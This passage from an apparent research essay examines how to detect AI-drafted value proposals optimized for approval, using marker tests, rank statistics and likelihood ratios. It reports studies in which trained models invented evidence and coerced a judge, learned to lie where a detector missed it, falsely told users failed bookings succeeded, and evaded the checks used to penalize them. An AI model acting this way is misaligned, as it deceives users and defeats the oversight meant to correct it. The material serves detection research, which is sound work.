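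Some students could listen to the interviewees' reasons, and the others saw only the scores. Both groups reached about 70% to 75% predicted support. Students who saw only scores wrote statements of somewhat lower overall quality (0.35 against 0.46), but the difference just missed statistical significance. One student in this group described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". Specificity barely differed between the groups (1.57 and 1.68 out of 3), so the interviews are evidence that some students used this tactic, but not that the whole group became vaguer.

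The support in that study was also only a language model's prediction, and the padding might not have persuaded real people. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested also favored vague answers more than people did, so vagueness could be a useful sign of optimization even if it isn't persuasive.

But not all vagueness is a tactic. The students wrote much more specific policies on the minimum wage than on hiring, whether or not they could see the interviewees' reasons. They knew less about hiring, and they may also have been tired, since they always wrote about it second. A drafting model may also be vague when it has little to say about a question.

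### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out whether ambiguity itself wins support, researchers would have to assign it at random. They could write two versions of about 20 proposals, one specific and one ambiguous, matched for length and tone. Human raters would use concrete cases to confirm that the versions differ in ambiguity. Other participants would state their views, read one version chosen at random, and vote on it. They would then say what they think the proposal implies in a few cases, learn how the AI system will apply it, and vote again.

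Suppose PLAIN and QUIET go to separate random samples, each with 100 readers who favour candour and 100 who favour gentleness. PLAIN gets 80 votes from the candour group and 30 from the gentleness group, while QUIET gets 70 from each, so QUIET leads by 140 to 110. QUIET's readers then learn that the chatbot will answer dying patients frankly. If 45 of its supporters in the gentleness group had expected the opposite and now withdraw, QUIET falls to 95 votes, below PLAIN's 110, so its lead depended on a misunderstanding.

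If those supporters knew the question was open and still endorse QUIET after the ruling, the result would look more like the agreements that Sunstein defends. The negative findings from Pol.is and the Habermas Machine would be much more convincing if QUIET never led in the first vote across many proposals. Asking participants to give up a little of their payment to support a proposal would also test the doubt Krupnikov and Ryan raised, by showing whether people who like an ambiguous text will do anything for it.

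## How easily an optimizer can avoid the markers

A marker resists evasion only if removing it makes the text less persuasive. If ambiguous proposals win no more votes than specific ones, a drafting system can write specifically without losing votes, and a detector that looks for ambiguity will soon find none. Evasion can be unintentional. A well-meaning developer who discards every draft that flatters the reader, then picks the most popular of the rest, ends up with an optimized text that contains no flattery.

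Removing a marker such as flattery can lower a text's predicted approval a little or a lot, depending on how much the marker raises it. Suppose a system writes sixteen drafts, eight of which praise the reader, and a reward model picks the one with the highest predicted approval. If praise has no effect on predicted approval, the best of all sixteen ranks on average at the 94th percentile of what the system can write, and the best of the eight without praise ranks at the 89th, so discarding the flattering drafts makes little difference. If the flattering drafts take the top eight places, however, the best of the others ranks on average only at the 47th percentile. The developer must then choose between a text that a detector can flag and one with much lower predicted approval, and readers benefit from either choice.

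### What removing each marker costs

Hardly any study has removed one marker from a text and measured how much less persuasive the text became, so the table relies on indirect evidence from earlier sections. The ratings in the last column are judgements.

| Marker | Evidence | Likely cost of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Open praise and agreement | Naveed and Fain: a less agreeable chatbot changed opinions about as often, but users found it less satisfying | Low for persuasion, higher for approval |
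| Guilt, fear and similar cues | Akbulut and colleagues: over three times as many cue-laden responses changed no more minds on public policy | Low |
| Superlatives and lopsided caveats | Salvi and colleagues: chatbots told to hide their intent sold fewer sponsored books | Moderate |
| Ambiguity | Dong and colleagues: ambiguous statements won no extra support across groups | Low with readers, higher with a reward model that favours vagueness |
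| Many checkable facts | Hackenburg and colleagues: the number of claims explained much of the difference in persuasion | High, but honest arguments contain many facts too |
| One-sided selection of true facts | None | No wording to remove |
| Recommendations that follow the audience | None; an inference | High, because one of two opposed audiences would stop approving |

How much an optimizer loses by avoiding the markers depends on what its training rewards. A system trained on a reward model that scores vague answers higher will lose reward when it becomes specific, even if real voters don't care. Vague wording is also easier to remove than ambiguity, because a text can sound decisive and still leave readers disagreeing about what it permits.

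The invented draft DENSE is the hardest case because it leaves out the patients who regretted asking for the truth. An omission contains no phrase for an optimizer to delete or for a detector that reads only the draft to find.

A recommendation that changes with the audience is a better target for detection than the markers. The opposite-audiences test detects this change in the system's behaviour, so rewording the drafts doesn't help an optimizer pass, although giving both audiences the same ambiguous text still would.

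### How subtle rewriting affects detection

Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) measured how well detectors perform when persuasion becomes less overt in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* They built Persuaficial, a benchmark of about 65,000 AI-written texts in English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian. They started with persuasive writing by people, using news paragraphs in all six languages and, in English only, diplomats' social media posts and arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change one another's minds.

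Four language models wrote four new versions of each human text. The first was a paraphrase with the same persuasive force, the second was meant to be more persuasive, and the third was meant to make the persuasion subtler and harder to detect. The fourth, "open-ended" version was a new persuasive text written from a neutral one-sentence summary. Two annotators checked 400 of the English results and agreed that 88% kept the facts, contained persuasion and followed the instruction.

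The same four models (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) then acted as detectors, given a definition of persuasion but no examples. In English, paraphrasing hardly changed their F1 scores. F1 averaged 5.33% higher on intensified texts than on human writing and 9.75% higher on open-ended texts, but 20.42% lower on subtly rewritten ones. The largest drop was 46%, for GPT-4.1 mini on news. The pattern was the same in the other five languages.

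Half the texts in each English test were persuasive, so a rule that flags every text scores 0.667. None of the four detectors beat that score on subtle texts from any of the three English sources, although Gemini came within 0.001 on the diplomats' posts. On the forum arguments, three of the four scored below 0.667 even on human writing. In the other languages, five of the 20 scores for subtle texts beat the score from flagging every text, which is 0.734 in German because more than half of the German texts were persuasive.

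A score below the baseline doesn't mean that a detector learned nothing, because F1 rewards frequent flagging. The published scores make it possible to work out how often each detector raised a flag. Every test on a given source used the same 500 non-persuasive human texts, so a detector's number of false flags, FP, stayed constant. With TP correct flags among 500 persuasive texts,

F1 = 2TP / (TP + FP + 500)

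GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.897 on open-ended news texts. If it caught all 500, it must have raised 115 false flags. With the same number of false flags, its score of 0.740 on human news means it correctly flagged 361 of 500 texts, or 72%. The table repeats this calculation for two detectors. Its results for subtle texts are averages over the four models that wrote them.

| Detector and source | Flagged: non-persuasive human texts | Flagged: persuasive human texts | Flagged: subtle AI texts | F1 on subtle AI texts |
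|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, news | 23% | 72% | 31% | 0.403 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, diplomats | 31% | 80% | 43% | 0.496 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, forum | 80% | 81% | 59% | 0.491 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, news | 46% | 89% | 71% | 0.652 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, diplomats | 60% | 97% | 80% | 0.666 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, forum | 95% | 98% | 90% | 0.629 |

On news texts, GPT-4.1 mini flagged human persuasion about three times as often as non-persuasive writing, but subtle AI persuasion only 1.4 times as often, so a flag was still weak evidence of subtle AI persuasion. On forum texts, a flag was evidence against it, because both detectors flagged the subtle AI texts less often than the human posts labelled non-persuasive. Gemini scored higher largely because it flagged more texts of every kind.

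The forum is probably the closest of the three sources to value proposals. Its posters are all trying to change someone's mind, even in posts labeled "non-persuasive", and a value proposal always asks for endorsement. The definition that Modzelewski and colleagues gave the detectors covers any encouragement to think in a particular way, so it fits almost every proposal.

Some features of the study make detection look harder than it has to be. The team prompted the detectors to be "very conservative" and to answer no when unsure, which lowers the number of texts they catch. The team also gave them no examples to learn from and ran them in mid-2025, so newer detectors might do better, though newer drafting models might also be subtler. A developer who selects for approval doesn't normally ask for persuasion that is hard to detect, so the subtle condition is closer to deliberate concealment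 than to ordinary optimization.

Annotators judged from the wording whether a text contained persuasion, but nobody measured whether it changed a reader's mind. The study therefore doesn't show how much persuasive force a text loses when the markers are removed. If subtle rewriting removed most of that force along with the obvious wording, the detectors were partly right not to flag those texts.

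The bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues offers a rough comparison. Chatbots told to hide their intent still achieved about 40% of the gain that open promotion had over simply listing sponsored books first. Those were conversations about novels, so the share could be quite different for written proposals.

### Whether the traces of subtlety could become markers

Subtle rewriting left traces of its own. Modzelewski and colleagues measured 196 features of grammar and vocabulary in 1,500 English texts and their AI-written counterparts, and expressed each difference as a paired Cohen's d:

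d = average difference / standard deviation of the differences

The subtle rewrites used "might" more often than the human originals (d of about 0.38 to 0.45), had a larger share of plain declarative sentences (d of 0.39 to 0.47), and used "you" less. The intensified texts had more comparatives and superlatives, and the open-ended ones had many more commands. If the differences followed a bell curve, a d of 0.45 would mean that the AI version scored higher than its original in about two thirds of pairs. The published figures for subtle rewriting by Gemma and Gemini are identical to four decimal places, so one set is probably a copying error and the evidence on "might" comes from fewer models than it appears to.

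"Might" is not a promising marker, although QUIET begins "AI systems might balance honesty with kindness". The study found more "mights" in AI persuasion than in human persuasion, but it did not include neutral AI writing, so the extra ones could come from any cautious AI text. Declarative sentences are even less promising, because principles are usually written that way and PLAIN is a single declarative sentence.

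The same problem affects the features that separated the two groups best, such as more varied vocabulary and less repetition. Simple classifiers trained on all the features told GPT-4.1 mini's open-ended persuasion from human persuasion with 97% to 98% accuracy, and its paraphrases with 74% to 76%. Such classifiers help identify whether a machine wrote a text, but someone judging a value proposal often knows that already and needs to compare the draft with control drafts from the same model.

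Even if "might" turned out to be more common in optimized drafts than in control drafts, it would be an easy marker to avoid. A system under any pressure to avoid the word could usually replace it with "may" or "could" without changing what the reader takes from the sentence.

### A prosecutor trained to win convictions

Persuaficial used prompts to ask for persuasion. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) instead trained models to persuade and observed which strategies appeared. The models played a courtroom game based on 1,221 criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. Each game has a fixed list of evidence, so it is possible to check whether the persuader invented anything.

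A small language model, Qwen3 with four or eight billion parameters, plays the prosecutor and sees all the evidence. A larger one, Qwen3.5-35B, plays the judge who decides the case and sees only what the prosecutor presents. The prosecutor sends three messages, and after each one this receiver states the probability that the defendant is guilty. A neutral receiver starts at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. The prosecutor's instructions include being honest about what it presents, but the reward doesn't depend on honesty:

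reward = final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score

The format score only encourages answers with the right layout. Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. Over 100 training steps, the average shift in the stubborn receiver's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger, out of a possible 0.9.

The team had a language model search the transcripts for 42 strategies, 11 of which they classed as misaligned. Four are distortive, such as inventing facts or misstating real evidence. The other seven are coercive, including threats, misstating the burden of proof, and "belief coercion" (telling the receiver what probability or verdict to adopt). After training, the number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%. Against the stubborn receiver, invented facts rose from about one per game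 to more than six.

In a case about stolen clothes, the model trained as prosecutor cited a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a pub, neither of which was in the evidence. It then claimed that "the evidence now strongly pushes the probability of guilt to over 90%". The same behavior appeared in games the models had not trained on, in which they sold houses or gave nutrition advice.

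To see which strategies paid, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 transcripts. Some cases have stronger evidence than others, and some combinations of model and prompt persuade better whatever the strategy. The researchers therefore removed the average effects of the case and of the model and prompt, both from the final belief and from the record of whether a strategy appeared, and correlated what was left:

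r_k = Corr(adjusted use of strategy k, adjusted final belief)

Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive correlations, and training had increased them the most. Legitimate strategies such as logical argument also correlated positively. The reward did not distinguish between the two kinds, so training could favour whichever was easiest to find.

Fabrication and coercion look like good markers here under the cost-of-removal principle, because a prosecutor that gave them up would seem to lose reward. But these are correlations, and the receiver was unusually easy to deceive because its instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was always true. Human readers have no such guarantee. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. An optimizer might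 therefore be able to drop its inventions without losing much persuasiveness with real readers.

The study's list of strategies also differs from the markers discussed so far. Compliments, appeals to guilt and fear, time pressure and claims about what the majority believes all count as aligned. Its results on misaligned strategies therefore don't show how persuasion training affects flattery or emotional pressure.

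As training progressed, the models accepted more of their own fabricated claims as true evidence. They also made more mistakes when asked in the role of prosecutor than when asked neutrally. Some fabrications may therefore have been errors rather than lies. Asking a drafting system to check its own proposal is a poor substitute for comparing each factual claim with the material the system received.

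### Penalizing the misaligned strategies

Wei and colleagues first gave the prosecutor definitions of all 42 strategies and marked the 11 it should avoid. Before training, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. Training on belief shift alone soon reversed this improvement. In one transcript, the model's reasoning included a promise to make no false claims, but the model then presented a letter that wasn't in the evidence.

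They then changed the reward:

new reward = old reward − 0.3 × (number of misaligned strategies found)

Three such strategies would cancel the largest possible gain against a stubborn receiver. Under this rule, a strategy is worth using only if it raises the final belief by more than 0.3 or escapes detection.

After 200 steps, the smaller prosecutor model used 57% fewer misaligned strategies and the larger one used 55% fewer. When the team had first trained them on clean examples written by GPT-5.4 mini, the reductions were 72% and 61%. Coercive strategies fell more than distortive ones. One possible reason is that telling a judge what to believe uses recognizable wording that a model can drop without changing its case, while dropping an invented confession would remove support for its argument.

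The penalty also counts each strategy only once per game. Any invented facts after the first don't increase the penalty, so the count of strategies could fall sharply while many of the fabrications remained.

With the penalty, training increased the belief shift by only 27% and 26%, or by 31% and 49% after the clean examples. Training on belief shift alone had increased it by about 76% and 132%, although those runs used a different prompt and fewer steps. The smaller gains suggest that the penalized strategies had made the proposals more persuasive, at least with this receiver.

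Teaching the models to recognize fabrications did not have the same effect. They became almost perfect at it but used about as many misaligned strategies as before. A model that can identify false claims can still make them when the reward favours them.

### When the judge is part of the training

Qwen3.5-35B, the language model that counted misaligned strategies in the final results, had also supplied the penalty during training. A lower count could therefore mean that the prosecutor behaved better, or that it learned to do similar things in ways this judge doesn't recognize, and both earn the same reward.

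Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prosecutor uses four misaligned strategies per game and the judge catches 90% of them, for a count of 3.6. After training, the count falls to 1.6. The prosecutor may now use only about 1.8 strategies per game, with the judge still catching 90% of them, or it may still use four, with the judge catching only 40%.

Wei and colleagues had doctoral students review the judge's verdicts on 30 transcripts, and the students agreed with 95% of them (a kappa of 0.81). This is good evidence that the judge understood the strategies, but weaker evidence that it assessed the penalized prosecutors accurately, because the students saw its verdicts before giving their own and the penalized models in the sample had completed only 100 of the 200 training steps. The agreement figure also pools penalized and untrained models, so it could hide lower accuracy on the penalized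 models' transcripts.

Other experiments show that training with a lie detector can make a model either honest or better at evading the detector. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models using a detector that checks a model's internal activations for signs of lying. A lie the detector missed earned 2 points, a true answer 1 and a lie it caught −1. The models became mostly honest when the detector caught a large enough share of lies or when training kept them close to an honest starting point. With weaker detectors, one training method produced models that lied in more than 85% of their answers and nearly always escaped detection.

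Those models must have learned which kinds of lie went unnoticed. If a detector catches a share t of lies at random, a lie earns 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, points on average, which is more than the 1 point for the truth only when t is below one third. But the models became overwhelmingly deceptive with detectors that caught up to about 70% of lies in the original data. With realistic detectors, deception stayed below 25% under a method that learned from fixed pairs of answers and so had less opportunity to try new ones.

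Text-based detectors of rhetorical markers are much less accurate than that, and sycophancy detectors get less accurate on unfamiliar models. Training a drafter against one of these detectors seems more likely to resemble the bad case than the good one. This inference extends findings on lies about stated facts to matters of style, and Cundy and Gleave deliberately created a situation in which undetected lies were rewarded.

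*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment that trained a booking assistant on ratings from simulated users, who disliked hearing that a booking had failed. The assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the false claims stopped, but the assistant began to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by questioning whether they should travel given the weather. A detector for false claims would have missed this new behavior.

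Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't detect the harmful behaviour either, because the models that Williams and colleagues had trained on user ratings scored about the same as before training. Adding safety data to the training sometimes improved the scores without reducing the harmful behaviour.

### An independent check

Testing whether a penalty improved a drafter's conduct requires a judge that was not used in training. In the invented example, suppose an independent judge catches 80% of misaligned strategies both before and after training. It would count 3.2 before training. After training, it would count about 1.4 if the prosecutor had improved, but still 3.2 if the prosecutor had only learned to evade detection by the original judge.

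*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescored answers from models trained to satisfy a list of criteria, using GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counted a criterion as met only if all three judged it met. The same arrangement would suit a check for misconduct, where the equally strict rule is to count a draft as clean only if all three models clear it. Using models from different companies makes it less likely that they share the training judge's blind spots, though all of them could still miss the same thing.

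The comparison should continue throughout training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger model from another family both score the drafter on unfamiliar tasks every 20 steps. The warning sign is that the training judge's score rises while the stronger model's falls. A constant difference in strictness can't produce that pattern, so the check works without knowing which judge is too lenient.

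Judges need regular checks because their mistakes can become more common as the model learns to exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that under one weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend. A judge that agrees with people halfway through training, as in the courtroom study, may therefore not be reliable on the final model.

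People should also label some of the drafts without seeing any model's verdict or knowing which drafts come from the penalized system. They should write down anything that seems unfair, even if it isn't on the list. A better judge will still miss whatever the list leaves out. *Checking the Checkers* reports that even with the strong medical judge, judges working without the list preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

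The courtroom study's list of 11 misaligned strategies doesn't include leaving out contrary evidence. In the case of the stolen clothes, the wife of one of the accused testified that she had carried the bag into the front room herself and didn't know how it had reached the back room, where a constable found the clothes. A prosecutor trained with the penalty no longer invented a confession or a video, but its first two messages left out her testimony, which might have helped the defence. The receiver's belief in guilt rose from 0.10 to 0.35 after the first message and to 0.82 after the second, which mostly repeated the same evidence.

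A prosecutor may be entitled to argue one side, and the audience knows the prosecutor might do so. Readers of a value proposal usually expect a fairer account. To test whether a proposal selectively omits facts, a reviewer can give an independent judge all the material the drafter had and ask which omitted facts an opponent would raise. The reviewer can then show those facts to readers who endorsed the proposal and have them vote again. If many change their votes, their original endorsements depended on the omissions.

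## From marker scores to a verdict

Suppose a reviewer has a value proposal of unknown history, a list of markers, and a judge that played no part in training the drafter. Getting from there to a verdict takes six steps:

1. Write down the two explanations to compare, the markers to count and the way to combine them, before reading the proposal.
2. Have the same model write control drafts from the same material.
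3. Mix the proposal with the control drafts, remove anything that identifies it, and score every draft in the same way.
4. See where the proposal ranks among the controls.
5. Turn the result into a likelihood ratio and use it to update the probability that someone optimized the proposal.
6. Report the result and its limits, whichever way it came out.

Choosing the markers before reading the draft stops the reviewer from fitting the test to the text. A reviewer who had already read MARKED, the invented draft in which only one future "can protect our children", could pick "mentions of children" as a marker and be almost sure of a high score.

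The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, sets similar rules for forensic scientists. They weigh their findings against two mutually exclusive explanations and should not see information they don't need, such as a suspect's previous convictions. For a value proposal, the people scoring the drafts shouldn't know which company wrote the suspect draft or how many votes it won.

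The alternative explanation has to be specific, such as "the same model wrote this without pressure to win approval." That is a fairer comparison than "nobody optimized this," which could describe a philosopher's essay or a chatbot's first attempt. Compared with the essay, any habit of machine prose would look suspicious. One control draft isn't enough, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, therefore draw many outputs under each condition and compare the two collections.

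### Ranking first among 20 drafts

Suppose the reviewer has 19 control drafts and one marker. If nothing distinguishes the proposal from the controls, each of the 20 drafts is equally likely to score highest, so the proposal ranks first with a chance of 1 in 20. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the general formula:

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

Here m is the number of controls and b is the number that score at least as high as the proposal. First place among 20 gives 1/20, or 5%, and third place gives 3/20, or 15%.

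The added ones count the proposal itself as one of the drafts. Without them, a proposal that ranked first would get a chance of zero, as if an ordinary draft could never come top. Phipson and Smyth found this mistake often in genetics. A researcher who tests each of 30,000 genes against 1,000 random reshufflings will get about 30 false zeros even if no gene has any effect. The mistake also matters with few controls. A reviewer with 20 controls who omits the ones and accuses whenever b/m is 5% or less will accuse 2 in 21 innocent drafts, or 9.5%.

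A few extra controls can make the test weaker. With 25 controls and a 5% limit, the proposal must still rank first, now among 26 drafts. The next useful number of controls is 39, because second place among 40 drafts then also qualifies. *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) examines this effect in tests that use random reshuffling.

Testing several markers raises the chance of a false alarm. If the markers are independent, the chance that an ordinary draft ranks first on at least one of k markers is 1 − 0.95^k:

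| Markers tested | Chance of ranking first on at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 7 | 30% |
| 10 | 40% |

The figure is lower if the markers overlap, but usually still above 5%. One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of markers. With seven markers, the proposal would then have to rank first among 140 drafts on one of them, which takes 139 controls. Another remedy, which needs fewer controls, is to combine the markers into one score beforehand, such as the average of each draft's seven ranks, and rank the drafts on that. An ordinary proposal then has a 1 in 20 chance again, however much the markers overlap, because every draft is scored the same way.

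A proposal that ranks first on marker scores probably differs from the controls, but the ranking doesn't show why. A different model version, a longer prompt or a house style could produce the same result, so the controls have to match the proposal in everything except the pressure to win approval.

### What a flag does to the probability

The rank test uses only the behaviour of ordinary drafts. To judge how probable optimization is, the reviewer also needs to know how often optimized drafts get the same result. The likelihood ratio combines the two rates:

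likelihood ratio = P(result if optimized) / P(result if not optimized)

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

No one has measured these rates for value proposals, so the example below uses rates from Jose and colleagues, whose classifier flagged 77% of Llama 3.1's propaganda and 14.4% of its neutral articles. Those texts were news, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but does not show how well such a classifier would work on proposals.

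A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.77 / 0.144, or 5.3. If the reviewer gave the proposal a 20% chance of being optimized before the test, the prior odds are 0.25. A flag raises the odds to 0.25 × 5.3, or 1.34, which is a probability of 1.34 / 2.34, or about 57%. If there is no flag, the likelihood ratio is 0.23 / 0.856, or 0.27, and the probability falls from 20% to about 6%.

Now assume that the optimizer avoids markers, as it might after its developers penalized them, and that the classifier flags only 30% of its drafts. The 30% is invented, though detectors did miss far more persuasion once a model had rewritten it to be subtle. An unflagged draft now has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.856, or 0.82, which lowers the probability only from 20% to about 17%. A flagged draft has a ratio of 2.1, which raises the probability only to 34%.

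| Probability before the test | After a flag | After no flag | After no flag, if the optimizer avoids markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 1% | 4% |
| 20% | 57% | 6% | 17% |
| 50% | 84% | 21% | 45% |

A reviewer who can't tell which kind of optimizer to expect can average the two flag rates. If both kinds are equally likely, the average is 53.5%, and the probability becomes 48% with a flag and 12% without one.

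The starting probability often matters more than the detector. In *Who Wrote This?* (2026), Schnell imagines a detector of AI-written essays that is right 95% of the time on both human and AI text. If 1% of essays come from AI, only 16% of the flagged essays do. If half of all essays come from AI, 95% of the flagged ones do. A reviewer of a value proposal should base the starting probability on facts about the drafting system. If the developer has announced that the system picks the most popular of sixteen candidates, the reviewer already knows that the text was optimized and doesn't need to count compliments to establish that.

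*Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) argues that the ratio is a personal judgement, so Bayesian theory does not support having an expert supply it for readers to combine with their own starting probabilities. The example illustrates this, since the same flag has a ratio of 5.3 or 2.1 depending on what one assumes about the optimizer. The paper still accepts the ratio as a means of communication if the expert thoroughly analyses its uncertainty. In practice, that means reporting a range and the assumption behind each end of it.

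### Why overlapping markers must not be multiplied

Suppose a proposal gets two flags, each with a ratio of 5. Multiplying them gives 25, which would raise a 20% probability to 86%. Multiplying is correct only if the markers are independent both among optimized drafts and among control drafts. Loaded language and virtue words clearly aren't independent, because a phrase like "honour human dignity" can trigger both. The invented counts below are for 100 drafts of each kind.

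| Flags | Optimized drafts | Control drafts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language only | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Virtue words only | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Both | 40 | 8 | 5 |
| Neither | 40 | 88 | 0.45 |

Each marker flags 50 optimized drafts and 10 controls, so each has a ratio of 5. The second flag adds no information, so both together also have a ratio of 5, and the probability should rise to 56% instead of 86%. The Forensic Science Regulator warns experts against this kind of double-counting. *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (2021) likewise concludes that the more strongly classifiers correlate, the less combining them should reduce uncertainty.

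With only two markers, a reviewer can count the combinations directly, as in the table. Seven markers have 128 combinations, too many to count reliably in a few hundred drafts. Logistic regression is the usual alternative. It fits one weight per marker to drafts of known history:

log likelihood ratio = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇x₇

Each x is a marker's score. The formula holds as written if the training set has equal numbers of optimized and control drafts. Two markers that always occur together share the weight that one of them would have had alone.

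In *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026) used this method to judge whether two blog posts had the same author. They combined five measures of style, such as the use of commas, with two measures from language models, and tested them on posts by 2,287 people. The combination gave larger ratios when it was right and smaller ones when it was wrong. The same approach should suit rhetorical markers, but someone would first have to collect enough optimized and control proposals.

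### The most that one selected draft can show

When a system optimizes only by selecting among drafts, any one draft can provide only limited evidence of optimization. Let p be the probability that the model writes a particular text on a single attempt. If the system generates n drafts, it can select that text only if the text is among them, which has probability at most np. Selection therefore makes no text more than n times as probable, so the likelihood ratio is at most n.

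The argument holds however the system chooses, whether by a simulated election or a reward model. It also covers markers, because the probability of a marker is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that contain it. If a system picks one of sixteen drafts, the ratio can't exceed 16, so no feature of a single draft can raise a 20% probability above 80%.

Few drafts come near the limit. If no two drafts have the same reward, the exact ratio is

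likelihood ratio = n × F^(n−1)

where F is the share of the model's possible drafts that have a lower reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, derive this form for a continuous range of drafts, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the version for a finite number of texts. With n at 16, the very best draft has a ratio of 16, but one that beats 90% of the others has a ratio of only 3.3. Below about the 83rd percentile the ratio is less than 1, so the draft is evidence against selection. Beirami and colleagues also proved that the logarithm of the ratio, averaged over selected drafts, is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For sixteen drafts that is 1.84, equivalent to a ratio of about 6.3.

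These figures apply only if the reviewer can see the reward. As Schnell explains, the overlap between two sources of text sets a minimum error for any detector. With equal numbers of selected and ordinary drafts, the best rule is to flag every draft above the 83rd percentile of reward. This catches 95% of the selected drafts and wrongly flags 17% of the ordinary ones, for an average error of 11%. A reviewer who sees only markers will do worse. In the earlier best-of-sixteen example, selection raised the share of flattering drafts from 10% to 18%, so flattery had a likelihood ratio of only 1.8.

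The rank test is also limited, even if the marker tracks the reward perfectly. Suppose the proposal is the best of 16 drafts. With the 19 controls, that makes 35 drafts, each equally likely to be the best, so the proposal beats every control with a probability of 16/35, or 46%. The test would therefore miss more than half of such proposals. When the proposal does rank first, the likelihood ratio is 0.46 / 0.05, or about 9.

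Training has no comparable limit, since it can make a rare kind of text thousands of times more common. The Habermas Machine uses both training and selection. Control drafts from its trained model could reveal only the effects of selection, so the controls would have to come from the model before training to reveal the effects of both. The limit on selection rises with the number of candidates, which was 16 in the published experiments but is 32 in an example in Tessler and colleagues' later paper.

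### Many drafts from one system

A single draft from an optimizer that avoids markers may look ordinary, but the optimizer can't easily hide a raised rate of flags across fifty drafts. If it wrote the drafts separately, a reviewer can multiply their likelihood ratios, because the result for one draft doesn't affect the result for the next.

Take the optimizer that the classifier flags 30% of the time, against 14.4% for control drafts. Suppose it writes 50 proposals and the classifier flags 15 of them. Each flag contributes a factor of 2.08 and each unflagged draft a factor of 0.82:

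2.08^15 × 0.82^35 ≈ 53

That raises a 20% probability to 93%. If the classifier flags only seven of the 50, close to the rate for control drafts, the combined ratio is 0.03 and the probability falls below 1%. Fifty drafts can therefore give a fairly clear answer either way, while one draft left the reviewer at 17% or 34%.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that detection is possible with enough samples whenever two sources of text differ at all. If the sources differ by δ, reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples, according to *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026). The two flag rates above differ by 0.156, which gives about 41 drafts.

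Developers may optimize only some proposals. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a similar problem, in which a company answers some requests with a different model from the one it advertises. If only a quarter of the proposals are optimized, the overall flag rate falls to 18.3% and the difference to 0.039, while the number of drafts needed rises to more than 650.

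Each proposal should have its own controls on the same question. A topic such as child safety will draw flags whoever writes about it, so comparing fifty proposals on that topic with controls on other topics would repeat the same error fifty times. The reviewer can rank each proposal's marker score among the scores of its own controls. If nobody optimized the proposals for persuasion, the ranks should be spread evenly, and a cluster near the top would be a warning.

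### Asking for approval again after a neutral restatement

Some checks don't depend on recognizing any particular marker. The most direct is to restate the proposal in neutral words and see whether people still vote for it. This differs from the earlier removal question, which was whether the neutral version still contains a reason.

Each reader should see only one version, chosen at random, because people who have already endorsed a proposal may want to appear consistent. The restatement must keep the rule and every reason for it, and people who apply both versions to the same concrete cases should reach the same verdicts. The double-rewrite method reduces the side effects of rewriting.

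A control draft needs the same treatment. Tessler and colleagues note that even ordinary polls can be sensitive to the wording of a question. We should therefore expect some change in approval with any text. The invented results below assume four groups of 200 readers.

| Draft | Approval, original wording | Approval, neutral restatement | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect proposal | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
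| Control draft | 62% | 58% | 4 points |

The proposal lost 16 points more than the control. With groups of this size, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 13 points, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true difference could be quite small. A reviewer would need well over a thousand readers per group to detect a difference of five points.

Changing a few suspicious words doesn't help an optimizer pass, because the test measures approval, not vocabulary. The result is also useful when a sincere campaigner wrote the proposal by hand, since an organization has reason to doubt any vote in which half the supporters withdraw their approval once the compliments are removed.

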